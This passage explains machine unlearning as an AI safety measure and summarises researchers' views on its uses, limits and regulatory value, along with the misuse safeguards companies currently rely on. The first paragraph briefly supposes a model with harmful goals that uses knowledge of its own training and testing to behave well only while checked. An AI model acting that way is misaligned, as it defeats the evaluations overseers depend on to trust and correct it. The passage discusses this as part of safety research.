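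They see unlearning as one of several safety measures and suggest uses besides hiding hazardous facts. A developer might use it to undo the effects of poisoned training data, or to remove what a model has learned about its own training and testing. A model with harmful goals could use that knowledge to behave well only while someone is checking. It would be difficult to test whether the removal had worked, since the model might infer its situation from the prompt.

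Bogen and colleagues are more sceptical and expect no great technical improvement soon. They compare wanting a model that can do "everything but X" to wanting a computer that can run every program except illegal ones. They still think unlearning can serve as evidence of reasonable effort. A regulator might decline to fine a company that has retrained its model without certain data and suppressed related answers, even if the model occasionally produces something similar. That standard suits privacy and copyright better than biological weapons, where a single failure could do great harm.

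No developer of a leading chatbot appears to have announced that it uses unlearning in a deployed model. *TRACE* asserts that real-world deployments mostly rely on approximate unlearning, but it names no product and cites only research papers about methods. Roland and colleagues describe three measures that AI companies currently use against misuse, all of which leave the knowledge in the weights: training models to refuse harmful requests, running classifiers that block dangerous queries, and restricting which customers can use which models.
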